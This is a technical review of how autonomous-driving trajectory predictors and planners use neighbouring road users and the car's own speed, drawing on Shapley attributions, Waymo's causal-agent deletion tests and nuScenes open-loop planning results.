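The team tested three published networks, Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++. They also built a variant, Trajectron++Edge, which has a deeper encoder for the target's history and gives each neighbour its own edge, whereas the original pools all neighbours of the same type. The datasets were ETH-UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD), which show mostly pedestrians and campus traffic, and nuScenes. For contrast, the team added SportVU, which tracks the ten players and the ball in professional basketball games, where nearly all players take the others into account as they move.

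On the first three datasets, the past path had by far the largest contribution and the social interaction score was close to zero. Makansi and colleagues also added a random agent to each scene, taken from another scene or another time. A random agent can't affect the target, so its contribution serves as a baseline. On these datasets, it was almost identical to that of the real neighbours. On the basketball data, real neighbours contributed clearly more than random ones. This comparison somewhat favours the real neighbours because it uses the largest of their ten contributions but only one random agent's. However, removing all the neighbours supports the same conclusion. The table shows minADE with all neighbours present and with all of them removed. Only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

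| Network | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 / 0.45 | – | – | – |
| PECNet | – | 9.29 / 9.28 | – | 7.95 / 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 / 0.31 | 1.35 / 1.35 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 4.86 / 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.39 / 1.39 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 4.78 / 7.49 |

Because minADE ignores the weights a model assigns to its predicted paths, including neighbours could have improved those weights without changing minADE. The negative log-likelihood rules this out for Trajectron++ on nuScenes, since it was slightly better without neighbours (0.50) than with them (0.52).

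The variant's error on nuScenes was nearly half that of the original. Removing all neighbours left the error at 0.26, so the gain must have come from something other than the interaction encoder. Without this test, a developer who had just redesigned that encoder might well have credited it with the improvement.

### Ignored neighbours or undemanding data

Makansi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the networks are "unable to reason about interactions" on the standard benchmarks. This can't be a general limit of the designs, because the same designs learned to use neighbours when trained on basketball data. A near-zero score for a network trained on nuScenes has two plausible explanations. The network may ignore neighbours even when they matter, which would be dangerous, or scenes in which they matter may be too rare to affect the average. Makansi and colleagues caution that a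 small value doesn't prove there is no influence. Such a value indicates a failure of the network only if we already know that the neighbour influenced the target.

Such scenes seem to be rare. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) searched four driving datasets for interactions, defined as two vehicles from different lanes that would reach the same point within three seconds of each other unless one of them changed speed. About 3% of scenarios contained an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1% an interaction among more. If using neighbours reduced a predictor's error by half a metre in every one of those scenarios, its average error would fall by only two centimetres. The definition excludes following a car in the same lane, so the share of scenes in which a neighbour matters is higher. Researchers who need interactive scenes still have to search for them. *Human-like autonomy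 emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes ranking 10,000 Waymo scenarios by how often the ego vehicle's path crossed another agent's, and keeping the top 200.

An earlier experiment on pedestrians gave networks the neighbours' true future paths, which no real predictor could have. According to *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019), the networks could not use even this information, so interactions are either unpredictable or have little effect on the average error. But one network predicted a path that collided with a neighbour whose future path it had been given, which looks more like a failure of the network than a lack of useful information.

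A better way to separate the two explanations is to create a scene in which a neighbour must matter. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations* with XHGP, a graph-based predictor trained on nuScenes. Judged by average error, XHGP seems to hardly use neighbours. Masking all other agents raised the minADE of its five most likely paths only from 1.27 to 1.38 metres, while masking all lanes raised it to 2.72. But when the team rerouted a bicycle across the target's path and removed the car in front, seven of the ten predicted paths slowed down sharply and the other three turned right. When they put a stopped car in front of another target, most of the predicted paths turned right instead of going straight on.

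So XHGP does respond to neighbours that block the way, at least in a few hand-picked scenes, and the small average effect of neighbours must come largely from the data. Makansi and colleagues analyse two individual scenes, both from basketball. In one, a counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed strongly and the target's past path relatively little. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, it remains unclear which of the two explanations is right.

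### Granger causality

Makansi and colleagues relate their method to Granger causality, which Clive Granger introduced in 1969. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if adding the past of $X$ to the past of $Y$ and of all other available series improves the prediction of $Y$. This justifies a causal conclusion only if influences take time to act, the data include every common cause, and the predictor makes full use of the information it has.

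Traffic can easily violate the second assumption. If two cars brake for a red light that is not among the inputs, the first car's braking helps to predict the second's without causing it. The third assumption fails whenever a network has not learned to use an influence that exists. So if the first two assumptions hold, a positive Shapley value is some evidence that a neighbour affects the target, but a value of zero is much weaker evidence that it does not. Granger's procedure compares a predictor trained with $X$ to another trained without it, whereas Makansi and colleagues remove neighbours from the input of a single trained network and average over subsets of the other inputs.

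### Excluding or randomising a feature

The accuracy lost by excluding a real influence can be a poor measure of its strength. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) shows that transfer entropy, a measure based on predictive gain, can be zero for two variables that strongly influence each other. For example, if two drivers each copy the speed the other had one second ago, each car's speed equals its own speed two seconds ago. A predictor given one car's past speeds therefore gains nothing from the other car's, even though the other car determines the first car's speed. Randomising would reveal this influence, because if the first driver were shown random speeds in place of the other car's, the first car's speed would become random too.

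The 2012 paper therefore measures the strength of an influence by "cutting" an edge, though not in the sense used by Makansi and colleagues, whose cut edges carry no information. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, the receiving variable gets an independent copy of its cause, and the measure is how far this moves the joint distribution from the observed one.

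The paradox is most serious if researchers retrain the predictor without the feature, because the new predictor can learn to use the substitute. If a network relies on the other car and is not retrained, its predictions will usually get worse when that car is removed. Makansi and colleagues also tried replacing each basketball player with a random player from another game and averaging over many replacements. This took more computation but led to the same conclusions for the one network and dataset they tested.

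Researchers who randomise inputs still disagree about where the random values should come from. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing them without regard to the other inputs, because replacing an input is an intervention and should not carry information about the inputs that remain. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the usual objection that this can give wrong explanations when inputs are highly correlated. On a road, an independent draw can put one car on top of another. Drawing values that fit the rest of the scene avoids this, but a line of braking cars then reveals the obstacle that the engineer meant to hide. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that such variants give very different results, so the axioms alone don't determine which one an engineer should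 use. For whole agents, simple deletion avoids the implausible scenes and shows how the prediction would differ if that car were not there, which is what an engineer is likely to want to know.

### Sensitivity is not the same as benefit

Other studies of trajectory predictors seem to contradict the near-zero scores. In *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation*, Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) applied integrated gradients to VectorNet, a predictor that represents paths and road markings as short line segments. Like Makansi and colleagues, they attributed the predictor's accuracy to its inputs, but their baseline replaced positions and speeds with random noise, because a speed of zero would mean a stopped car.

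Lu and colleagues trained VectorNet on one site at a time and tested it on six. A network trained on a Chinese expressway missed the target's final position in 10% of cases at its own site and in 70% to 89% elsewhere. One trained on an American roundabout missed in 21% of cases at its own site and in 28% to 55% elsewhere. At an intersection new to both networks, the expressway network's attribution was 68% to the target's history, 28% to other agents and 4% to the map, compared with 58%, 26% and 16% for the roundabout network. Lu and colleagues think the expressway network did poorly partly because it made little use of the map. That is plausible, since road layout is of little help in predicting expressway traffic, but the roundabout network also had more than twice as many training examples, which could also explain the difference.

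The 26% to 28% for other agents compares real neighbours with neighbours whose positions are noise, so it does not show that real neighbours improved the predictions by that much. A network can predict badly when given noise even if it would do as well with no neighbours as with real ones. An input can also have high attribution when the network uses it poorly. In one failure, the network gave considerable weight to stop lines, which its training site did not have, but still could not use them to find the right path.

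Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) measured sensitivity more directly in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*. They tested two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, both trained on a small subset of nuScenes. They changed one input at a time by half its range and recorded the percentage increase in average displacement error. Nearly all the sensitivity was to the target's most recent position and velocity.

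Much of this comes from how the two predictors are built rather than from what they learned. Trajectron++ computes the path from the current position and velocity using a model of vehicle motion, while AgentFormer uses the current state to convert its output back to map coordinates. Moving the starting point by 40 metres therefore moves the predicted path with it. When Gibson and colleagues kept the starting state of Trajectron++'s motion model correct, the median increase was 83.4% for changes to the history and 85.5% for changes to the map image, so the history no longer dominated. The dependence on the current state probably also explains part of the past path's large share in the Shapley analysis, where the baseline sets the target's velocity to zero.

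Changing the graph nodes that represent agents raised Trajectron++'s error by a median of 41.8%. Deleting neighbouring agents did not raise the error of the Trajectron++ model that Makansi and colleagues tested. The two results come from different training sets, but they would be compatible even if the training sets were the same, because corrupted information about a neighbour can make a prediction worse even when correct information does not make it better.

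### Explainers for graph predictors

Graph-based predictors also allow explanations in terms of edges. *SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021) compared attention weights with integrated gradients on the edges of such a network and found similar results in four scenes. Some strong edges led to parked cars. The paper suggests that the network used them to locate the road boundary, which makes sense because it had no map as input. An agent can therefore matter to a prediction without interacting with the target.

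For XHGP, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues used GNNExplainer, which learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every edge and feature. It searches for a mask that keeps the predicted path close to the original while switching off as much of the graph as possible. They then tested the parts with mask values of at least 0.8, counting a predicted path as changed if it moved by two metres or more. Removing these parts changed the path in 47% of scenes. Keeping only these parts changed it in 97%, so the parts marked as important were almost never enough to reproduce the prediction. Attention weights did about as badly, at 57% and 96%. The two methods often highlighted the same edges, but this agreement is weak evidence that either explanation is reliable, because the parts each method selected were rarely sufficient on their own.

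### Newer predictors

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the Shapley analysis on five newer predictors. Computing exact values takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ neighbours, or nearly 17 million for 24, so they estimated the values by sampling random orderings of the neighbours. They then computed minADE with all neighbours, with none, and with only those whose Shapley values showed that they had improved the prediction.

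| Network | Dataset | All neighbours | None | Only helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 1.221 | 0.912 |

These networks gain more from neighbours than the older ones did. Removing all neighbours raises the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on Waymo's data. The datasets and settings differ too much to say how much of the difference comes from better designs and how much from more demanding scenes.

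Jost and colleagues report that harmful neighbours nearly cancel the effect of helpful ones, but their figures support a weaker claim. On QEANet, helpful neighbours reduce the error by 0.155 metres and the others increase it by 0.092 metres. On MTR and EDA, the others barely increase it. The researchers also chose the neighbours with the true path already known, which is bound to favour the chosen group. Even an ideal predictor would have harmful neighbours in some scenes, for example when a driver who would normally have given way did not. Harmful neighbours had a much larger effect on validation scenes than on training scenes, which is better evidence of a flaw because it suggests that QEANet had learned patterns that held only in its training data.

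The team then trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Repeated analyses of the same network were consistent about which neighbours helped it, but agreement between networks was close to chance. A Shapley value for a particular neighbour therefore describes one training run and may not hold for the next. For MTR, the helpful neighbours also matched only weakly with the agents that human labellers had marked as relevant to the driving.

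## Waymo's test of deleting irrelevant road users

Shapley values measure how much a neighbour helped a prediction, but not whether that neighbour should have influenced it at all. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), a team from Google and Waymo, tried to settle that question in *Causal Agents*, the source of the human labels that Jost and colleagues used for comparison. Labellers marked every agent in Waymo's recordings that mattered to the ego vehicle's driving. The team then deleted agents from the scenes and checked how trajectory predictors' outputs changed.

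### Who counts as causal

The labellers worked on the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which is not normally used for training. They watched 20-second scenes in a three-dimensional viewer. Their instructions defined a causal agent as one whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including through what it was likely to do next. They were told to include any agent they were unsure about.

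Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. The rule is generous because keeping an irrelevant agent does less harm than deleting a relevant one, which changes what a good driver would do. Even so, only 13% of agents were causal on average. Causal agents were an average of 28.4 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Most causal agents had votes from all five labellers, but 24% had only one.

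The labellers did not have to trace chains of influence. If the ego vehicle was behind a queue of five cars, they were expected to mark only the nearest one, even though the first car's braking could eventually force the ego vehicle to brake too.

### Four deletions and a definition

Roelofs and colleagues made four altered versions of the validation set. They removed all non-causal agents from the first and all causal agents from the second. From the third, they removed all stationary agents, such as parked cars, whether or not they were causal. For the fourth, equal-number version, they removed as many randomly chosen non-causal agents from each scene as it had causal agents.

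Let $X$ be a scene, $Y$ the path the ego vehicle took, and $f$ the true relationship between scenes and paths. A change $\Delta X$ to the scene is non-causal if

$$f(X+\Delta X)=f(X)=Y$$

and a network $\hat f$ is robust if, for every such change,

$$\hat f(X+\Delta X)=\hat f(X)$$

A robust network can still be wrong under this definition, as long as it is wrong in the same way before and after the deletion. The labels only concern influence on the ego vehicle, so the networks in the test predicted the ego vehicle's path.

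The main measure is how much a deletion changes the prediction's error, rather than the prediction itself. The error is minADE with six predicted paths, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. As a check, the team also measured the overlap between the areas covered by the six paths before and after a deletion. This measure doesn't require the true path, and it gave much the same ranking of the deletions.

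### What the 25% to 38% measures

The test covered MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, three networks of different designs. The table shows how deleting all non-causal agents affected the versions trained to predict only the ego vehicle.

| Network | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Average absolute change per scene (m) | Change relative to minADE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
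| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the result as a 25–38% relative change in minADE. It would be easy to conclude that errors grew by that much, but MultiPath++'s average error rose by only 5%, SceneTransformer's by 6% and Wayformer's by 3%. The headline figure comes from a different quantity,

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert m'_i-m_i\rvert$$

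where $m_i$ and $m'_i$ are the minADE in scene $i$ before and after the deletion. Roelofs and colleagues divide it by the average original minADE.

The two results differ so much because the deletion improved the predictions in many scenes and worsened them in others. Suppose two scenes have errors of 0.3 and 0.5 metres and the deletion swaps these errors. The average error stays at 0.4 metres, but the average absolute change is 0.2 metres, or 50%. For MultiPath++, the scenes that got worse raised the average error by 0.080 metres and the scenes that improved lowered it by 0.061. Adding these figures gives the average absolute change of 0.141 in the table, and subtracting them gives the 0.019 rise in average error.

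The absolute change is the better measure of robustness, since a prediction that depends on an irrelevant parked car is defective even if the dependence happens to make it more accurate. But it doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost. The relative change also depends on the network's original error. A version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all agents changed by 0.226 metres, far more than the version in the table, but its original error was so large (0.900) that the relative change was only 25.1%, the lowest of any network in the test.

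In most scenes, minADE changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a long tail of scenes it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight. In one example, SceneTransformer's six predicted paths included the ego vehicle's actual right turn before the deletion but not after it. The paper does not report the share of scenes with such large changes.

### Deleting the agents that matter

| Agents deleted | Average absolute change, six networks (m) | Scenes in which MultiPath++ improved |
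|---|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 | 42.7% |
| All non-causal | 0.131 | 43.0% |
| All stationary | 0.089 | 51.0% |
| Non-causal, equal number | 0.051 | 49.6% |

The averages cover both the versions of the networks trained on the ego vehicle alone and those trained on all agents. Deleting equal numbers of causal and non-causal agents gives a fairer comparison, because there are nearly seven times as many non-causal agents. In that test, the networks were about three times as sensitive to causal agents. When the numbers were not matched, they were almost as sensitive to non-causal agents as to causal ones. Distance may explain some of the threefold difference, because causal agents are closer and most of the networks responded less to agents far away.

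Roelofs and colleagues were surprised that deleting causal agents improved the prediction in 42.7% of scenes. This is less surprising given that the figure counts every improvement, however small. A deletion with no real effect would raise the error in about half the scenes and lower it in the other half, roughly as happened with stationary agents and with the equal-number deletion. Removing causal agents therefore harmed the predictions more often than not, though one would expect a clearer effect.

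The broad definition of "causal" may partly explain this, since it includes agents that would have made a driver more alert even if they did not alter the recorded path. The ego vehicle's history can also reflect its reaction to an agent. If the vehicle is already braking for a pedestrian, a network can predict further braking from the falling speed alone. More worryingly, the networks may misinterpret causal agents, which would fit the weak match that Jost and colleagues found for MTR between helpful neighbours and labelled ones.

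### Four explanations

Roelofs and colleagues propose four reasons for the sensitivity to irrelevant agents. Their evidence is suggestive, but much of it consists of individual scenes chosen because the change was large.

A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data, such as a link between a full car park in the distance and a particular manoeuvre. MultiPath++ began to overfit after 210,000 training steps, and the team continued training it to a million. In the scene they show, the overfitted version predicted that the ego vehicle would slow down once the irrelevant agents were deleted, although the road was now emptier. The version from step 210,000 did not make this mistake.

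The training data may also have contained few scenes with so few agents. The team's finding that sensitivity increased with the share of agents deleted supports this explanation, but we would also expect that result if the networks depended slightly on each deleted agent.

A third suggestion is that the networks use other agents to work out where the road is, even though they receive a detailed map. After a deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. SceneTransformer predicted an unusually wide turn, possibly because the deletion removed the stationary cars that marked the cross street. These mistakes are hard to explain if the network takes the road layout from the map, although an unfamiliar input could also have caused them. Deleting only stationary agents changed the predictions about two-thirds as much as deleting all non-causal agents. This fits the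 suggestion, but the effect could also be large because there are many parked cars.

The last explanation is that deleting a road user can change which manoeuvres a network's six paths cover. Training doesn't force a network to cover every possible manoeuvre, so it may use several paths for going straight at different speeds and none for turning right. This probably accounts for some of the largest changes in minADE. Since minADE ignores the paths' weights, a jump of several metres could mean the loss of a path with a weight of 0.02, which would hardly matter to a planner, or of one with a weight of 0.6, which would be a serious failure.

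### Are emptied scenes a fair test?

Deleting all non-causal agents removes, on average, 87% of the agents in a scene. The result can be quite unnatural because the remaining cars may brake for vehicles that are no longer there, which would not happen even on a real street that is just as empty at night. Failure on such a scene therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned something that would cause trouble on a real road.

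The equal-number deletion leaves most of the scene intact and had a much smaller effect. MultiPath++'s average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.378 metres, and the absolute change fell to between 8% and 16% of the original error, depending on the network. Much of the headline result is therefore due to the number of agents removed. But the remaining effect cannot be due to an empty scene, so at least some of the sensitivity is real.

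The drop also doesn't show that the emptier scene caused the rest of the change, because many small dependencies on individual agents could explain the difference between the two deletions. If deleting each irrelevant agent moved the error up or down at random, the typical change would grow with the square root of the number deleted. Non-causal agents outnumber causal ones by about 6.7 to one, so this rough calculation gives a ratio of about 2.6 (the square root of 6.7), which is also the ratio of 0.131 to 0.051.

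Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. Labellers judged agents one at a time, but the test removes them in groups. The labellers also ignored indirect influence, so the test deletes the cars at the front of a queue and counts any change in the prediction as a fault. If the ego vehicle would have driven differently without those cars, the deletion was causal and the network was right to change its prediction.

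Researchers cannot replay a real street scene with some of the cars removed, so Rahimi and colleagues used a pedestrian simulator. They removed agents, ran the scene again and recorded how one pedestrian's path changed. Removing more than two agents together often changed the path, even when removing each one alone had not. They also tested six settings of recent prediction networks by removing one agent at a time. The networks misjudged the effect of removal by 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal agents and by 0.33 to 0.72 for causal agents, whose influence they tended to underestimate. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that networks are already partly robust to irrelevant agents and that the bigger problem is how they handle relevant ones.

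The second half of that conclusion is convincing for their simulator, but the first half is slightly overstated. The average prediction error in the same test was 0.24 to 0.33, so a single irrelevant pedestrian out of about a dozen shifted the prediction by roughly 8% to 18% of the average error. The results also may not apply well to real traffic, because the simulated pedestrians follow simple rules and have a restricted field of view.

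### Dropping agents in training, and more data

One remedy is to delete agents at random during training, so that the network learns not to rely on them. Roelofs and colleagues first tried this without using the labels, on the version of MultiPath++ that predicts all agents. Dropping each background agent with a probability of 0.1 reduced the average absolute change from 0.226 to 0.209 metres but raised the original error from 0.900 to 0.948. Dropping only stationary background agents worked better, with a change of 0.183 and an error of 0.819. Stationary agents are less likely to be causal, so deleting them is less likely to make the recorded path the wrong answer.

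The researchers then added about 30,000 labelled validation scenes to the training set, randomly dropped non-causal agents from them, and tested on the remaining labelled scenes. For the version of MultiPath++ that predicts only the ego vehicle, the change in error fell from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, or from 38.0% to 37.0% of the original error. That is very little improvement for a method that needs five people to label every scene. The simple rule about stationary agents reduced the change more, though it was tested on a different version of the network.

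More training data also helped. The team trained the all-agents version of MultiPath++ on random subsets of the data, three of each size, then tested it with all non-causal agents deleted, as before.

| Share of training data | minADE before (m) | Average absolute change (m) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.222 | 0.448 | 37.0% |
| 20% | 1.039 | 0.386 | 37.2% |
| 50% | 0.947 | 0.266 | 28.0% |
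| 80% | 0.901 | 0.236 | 26.2% |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.226 | 25.1% |

With ten times as much data, the change in metres was half as large. Most of the gain came before the 50% mark, so collecting more of the same kind of driving looks like a slow way to remove the rest. Both remedies should help against overfitting as well as unfamiliar scenes, so their success isn't evidence for one cause over the other.

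### Predictors designed to ignore irrelevant agents

Later researchers built the selection of relevant agents into the network. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) describes CRiTIC, which adds a small network to a predictor based on MTR. The small network estimates, for every pair of agents, whether one influences the other. The predictor then blocks information from agents classified as irrelevant and receives noise in its place during training. A penalty keeps the number of open links low, so the small network learns, without human labels, to keep links to the agents that most improve the prediction.

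*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) takes a less direct approach, splitting the network's internal features into a "causal" and a "spurious" set. During training, it randomly disturbs the spurious set and penalises the network if its error varies as a result. The final prediction uses only the causal set.

Both teams used Waymo's labels to test their networks. The table compares how versions trained to predict only the ego vehicle performed before and after all non-causal agents were deleted.

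| Network | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Relative absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links open | 0.362 | 0.380 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links open | 0.389 | 0.399 | 9.9% |
| CaDeT | 0.253 | 0.254 | 10% |
| CaDeT, half the training data | 0.298 | 0.336 | 14% |

CRiTIC's predictions were steadier than MTR's but less accurate, even in the emptied scenes. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a network that ignored every other agent would get a perfect robustness score, and they advise tuning the number of open links through a safety analysis. The links agreed only moderately with the human labels, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.13, assuming that 13% of agents are causal.

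Ahmadi and colleagues also trained CRiTIC on some locations in another dataset and tested it on others. The gap in average error between familiar and new locations was 29% smaller for CRiTIC than for MTR, mainly because CRiTIC did worse on the familiar ones (0.19 against 0.14). On new locations, CRiTIC's average error was 0.39 against MTR's 0.42, and both models had the same error at the end of the path.

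CaDeT looks better than MTR because it was both steadier and more accurate. With half the training data, its absolute change remained small, but its average error rose by 13% after the deletion, about twice as much as MTR's. The two networks also differ throughout their design, and when Pourkeshavarz and colleagues removed CaDeT's components one at a time, they measured accuracy on a different dataset, so we can't tell how much of its steadiness comes from separating the features. The comparison also covers only the deletion of non-causal agents. Without the matching result for causal agents, a low score could mean that the network has learned which agents matter or that its predictions depend little on any of them.

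Jost and colleagues ran both deletions on MTR and EDA. They added an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about other agents the predictor can use, given the information it already has about the target.

| Network | Change after deleting non-causal agents | Change after deleting causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6% | 58.1% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |
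| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8% | 65.6% |

The bottleneck reduced sensitivity to both kinds of agent in nearly the same proportion. It also made the predictions slightly more accurate, but Jost and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help a network tell causal agents from non-causal ones. Even without it, both networks reacted over four times as strongly to causal agents. In the 2022 test, the two kinds of deletion had similar effects, so newer predictors may be more selective. However, the training setups differ, and this can change the results substantially, as with MTR's 12.7% here and 21.5% in the previous table.

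The *ControlledShifts* benchmark (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder version of the test. They held back the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained networks on the rest, and then deleted the non-causal agents from the held-back scenes. The average minADE was higher than on ordinary scenes by 23% for Wayformer, 24% for MTR, 30% for AutoBot and 35% for SceneTransformer. These figures are similar to the 25–38% from 2022, but they are much worse because they are increases in the average error.

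Part of the rise must come from the crowded scenes being harder to predict, not from the deletion. Navarro and colleagues also trained a simple network that sees only the ego vehicle's past path, so removing other agents cannot affect it. Its minADE still rose by 6%, and its error at the end of the path rose by 12%, over half of Wayformer's 21%. The rest of Wayformer's rise could come from the missing agents or from the difficulty of using a map and neighbours in unfamiliar places. Testing on the same crowded scenes with every agent present would help to separate the two.

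None of these experiments used the predictions to steer a car, so they cannot show whether a steadier predictor makes driving safer. Researchers have started to apply the same ideas to traffic simulators and planners. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) proposes judging learned traffic simulators by how they move the agents that are causal to the ego vehicle. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes deleting one perceived object at a time from inside a planner and measuring how far the planned path moves. It uses physics instead of labellers' judgement to decide whether an object should matter. The planner's reliance on an object is spurious if deleting it moves the path a lot even though the object could not physically have affected the decision.

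## Planners on nuScenes that rely on the car's own speed

Waymo's test removed road users from the networks' input but kept the map and the ego vehicle's motion. In 2023, two teams gave planners only the ego vehicle's motion and a route command. These planners did about as well as the leading end-to-end systems on the nuScenes open-loop test.

### A planner without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-layer network that plans the ego vehicle's path for the next three seconds from 21 numbers. Twelve give the vehicle's position and heading at four recent moments, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode the command (left, straight or right). The network's average L2 error was 0.29 m, compared with 1.03 m for UniAD and 0.37 m for VAD, an end-to-end planner that also receives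 the ego status.

The team added the inputs one group at a time. With the past path alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m. The command contains information about the future path, because researchers derive it from the recording. "Left" means that the car moved more than two metres to the left in the following three seconds.

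VAD's collision rate was lower, 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues point out that this is a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The usual software also marks obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, so coarse that about 2% of the human drivers' paths count as collisions.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using the past path as an input because a human driver, not the planner, produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. They also built BEV-Planner, a deliberately simple planner that converts camera images into a grid of features seen from above and predicts the path from that grid. It uses no training labels for objects or lanes. BEV-Planner++ is the same network with ego status added. The team scored everything with the same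 software and a finer grid, averaging over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The last column shows a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross a curb or other road boundary.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
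| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| BEV-Planner | yes | no | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
| BEV-Planner++ | yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had larger L2 errors than a rule that drives straight on. With it, they came close to Ego-MLP but did not beat it. Ego status can also enter a planner unnoticed. The published UniAD code does not pass it to the planning module, but an earlier stage uses it to build the bird's-eye view. Removing it from that stage raised the error from 0.66 m to 1.03 m. Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing planners without checking where each one receives ego status.

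### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP scores well without cameras, but VAD has cameras and might still use them. To test this, Li and colleagues altered one input at a time in the published VAD network that uses ego status.

| Input to VAD | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |
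| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its L2 error rose by only nine centimetres. Li and colleagues describe the planning as largely unaffected, which is fair for L2 error but understates the change in the other two measures. Collisions rose by almost two-thirds and curb collisions by half. At the three-second horizon, across 5,119 test samples, the number of paths that hit something rose from about 34 to 62, and the number that crossed a curb rose from about 260 to 400. The images therefore helped somewhat, mostly in a small minority of scenes that have little effect on the average L2 error.

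When given a speed of zero, VAD planned to stay almost where it was, so its 6.16 m error is roughly the distance the human drove. If the human drives at speed $v$ and the path has a point every half second, a stationary plan has an average error of $0.75v$ up to one second, $1.25v$ up to two and $1.75v$ up to three. The measured errors were 3.81, 6.19 and 8.48 m, which all fit a $v$ of about 5 m/s. Halving the input speed or raising it by half should then produce about half the error, and it did. VAD evidently stretches or shrinks its path almost in proportion to the speed it receives.

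### Straight roads and the curb test

Li and colleagues trace the result partly to the dataset, in which 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. In these scenes, keeping the current speed and direction for three seconds is nearly always close to what the human driver did. A network can therefore eliminate most of its training error using a few numbers about the car's motion, long before it has learned to extract anything useful from six images. BEV-Planner++ did learn much faster than BEV-Planner. Its internal features were most active right around the car and often behind it, while BEV-Planner's were most active on the road ahead.

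The metric also contributes, because L2 error treats being half a metre too far forward the same as being half a metre over the curb. Ego-MLP has a lower L2 error than the version of UniAD that uses ego status, but Ego-MLP's curb-collision rate is nearly twice as high because it has no input showing where the road bends. BEV-Planner++ ties for the lowest L2 error in the table but has a higher curb-collision rate than Ego-MLP.

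Training BEV-Planner to map the road as well improved some results and worsened others. Its curb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m. Its rate of collisions with other road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight stretches. Only 13% of the test samples were turns, so the average rate of these collisions rose, and a developer relying on the usual scores would have dropped the mapping task.

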